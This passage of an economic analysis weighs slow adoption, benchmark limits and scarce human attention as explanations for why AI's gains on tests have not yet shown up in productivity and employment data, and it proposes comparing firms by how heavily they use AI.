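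History supports the slow adoption explanation. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe the usual order for technologies that spread through the whole economy. Abilities improve and costs fall first, then firms invest and adopt, and only later do productivity and employment change measurably. The companies in Anthropic's interviews often found AI most valuable when they reorganised jobs around it, which takes longer than buying access. People also improve with practice. When Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks, conversations succeeded about three percentage points more often for users who had signed up at least six months earlier, although those who found Claude useless had probably already left.

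The argument that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities is weaker for the Remote Labor Index than for tests made of short questions, because the index uses whole projects that somebody paid for. But it still leaves out finding the client, agreeing on what the client wants and taking responsibility for the result. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, warned that gains on single tasks don't automatically become gains for a firm, and that quality can fall when people rely on AI for tasks beyond its ability. However, OpenAI's revenue has nearly tripled in a year and many of Anthropic's customers are hiring less, which would be hard to explain if test scores were mostly misleading.

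Current data therefore point to a combination of slow adoption in most firms and scarce human attention in the most advanced ones. Poor measurement probably contributes too, though nobody can yet say how much. Employment figures alone may not settle the question soon. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth.

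A better test would compare firms that use AI to different degrees as the models improve. If slow adoption is the main cause, the gap in output between the heaviest users and other firms should keep widening with each new model. If human tasks are the main cause, the heaviest users' overall output should rise less with each new model, while their staff spend a growing share of the week checking the agents' work.
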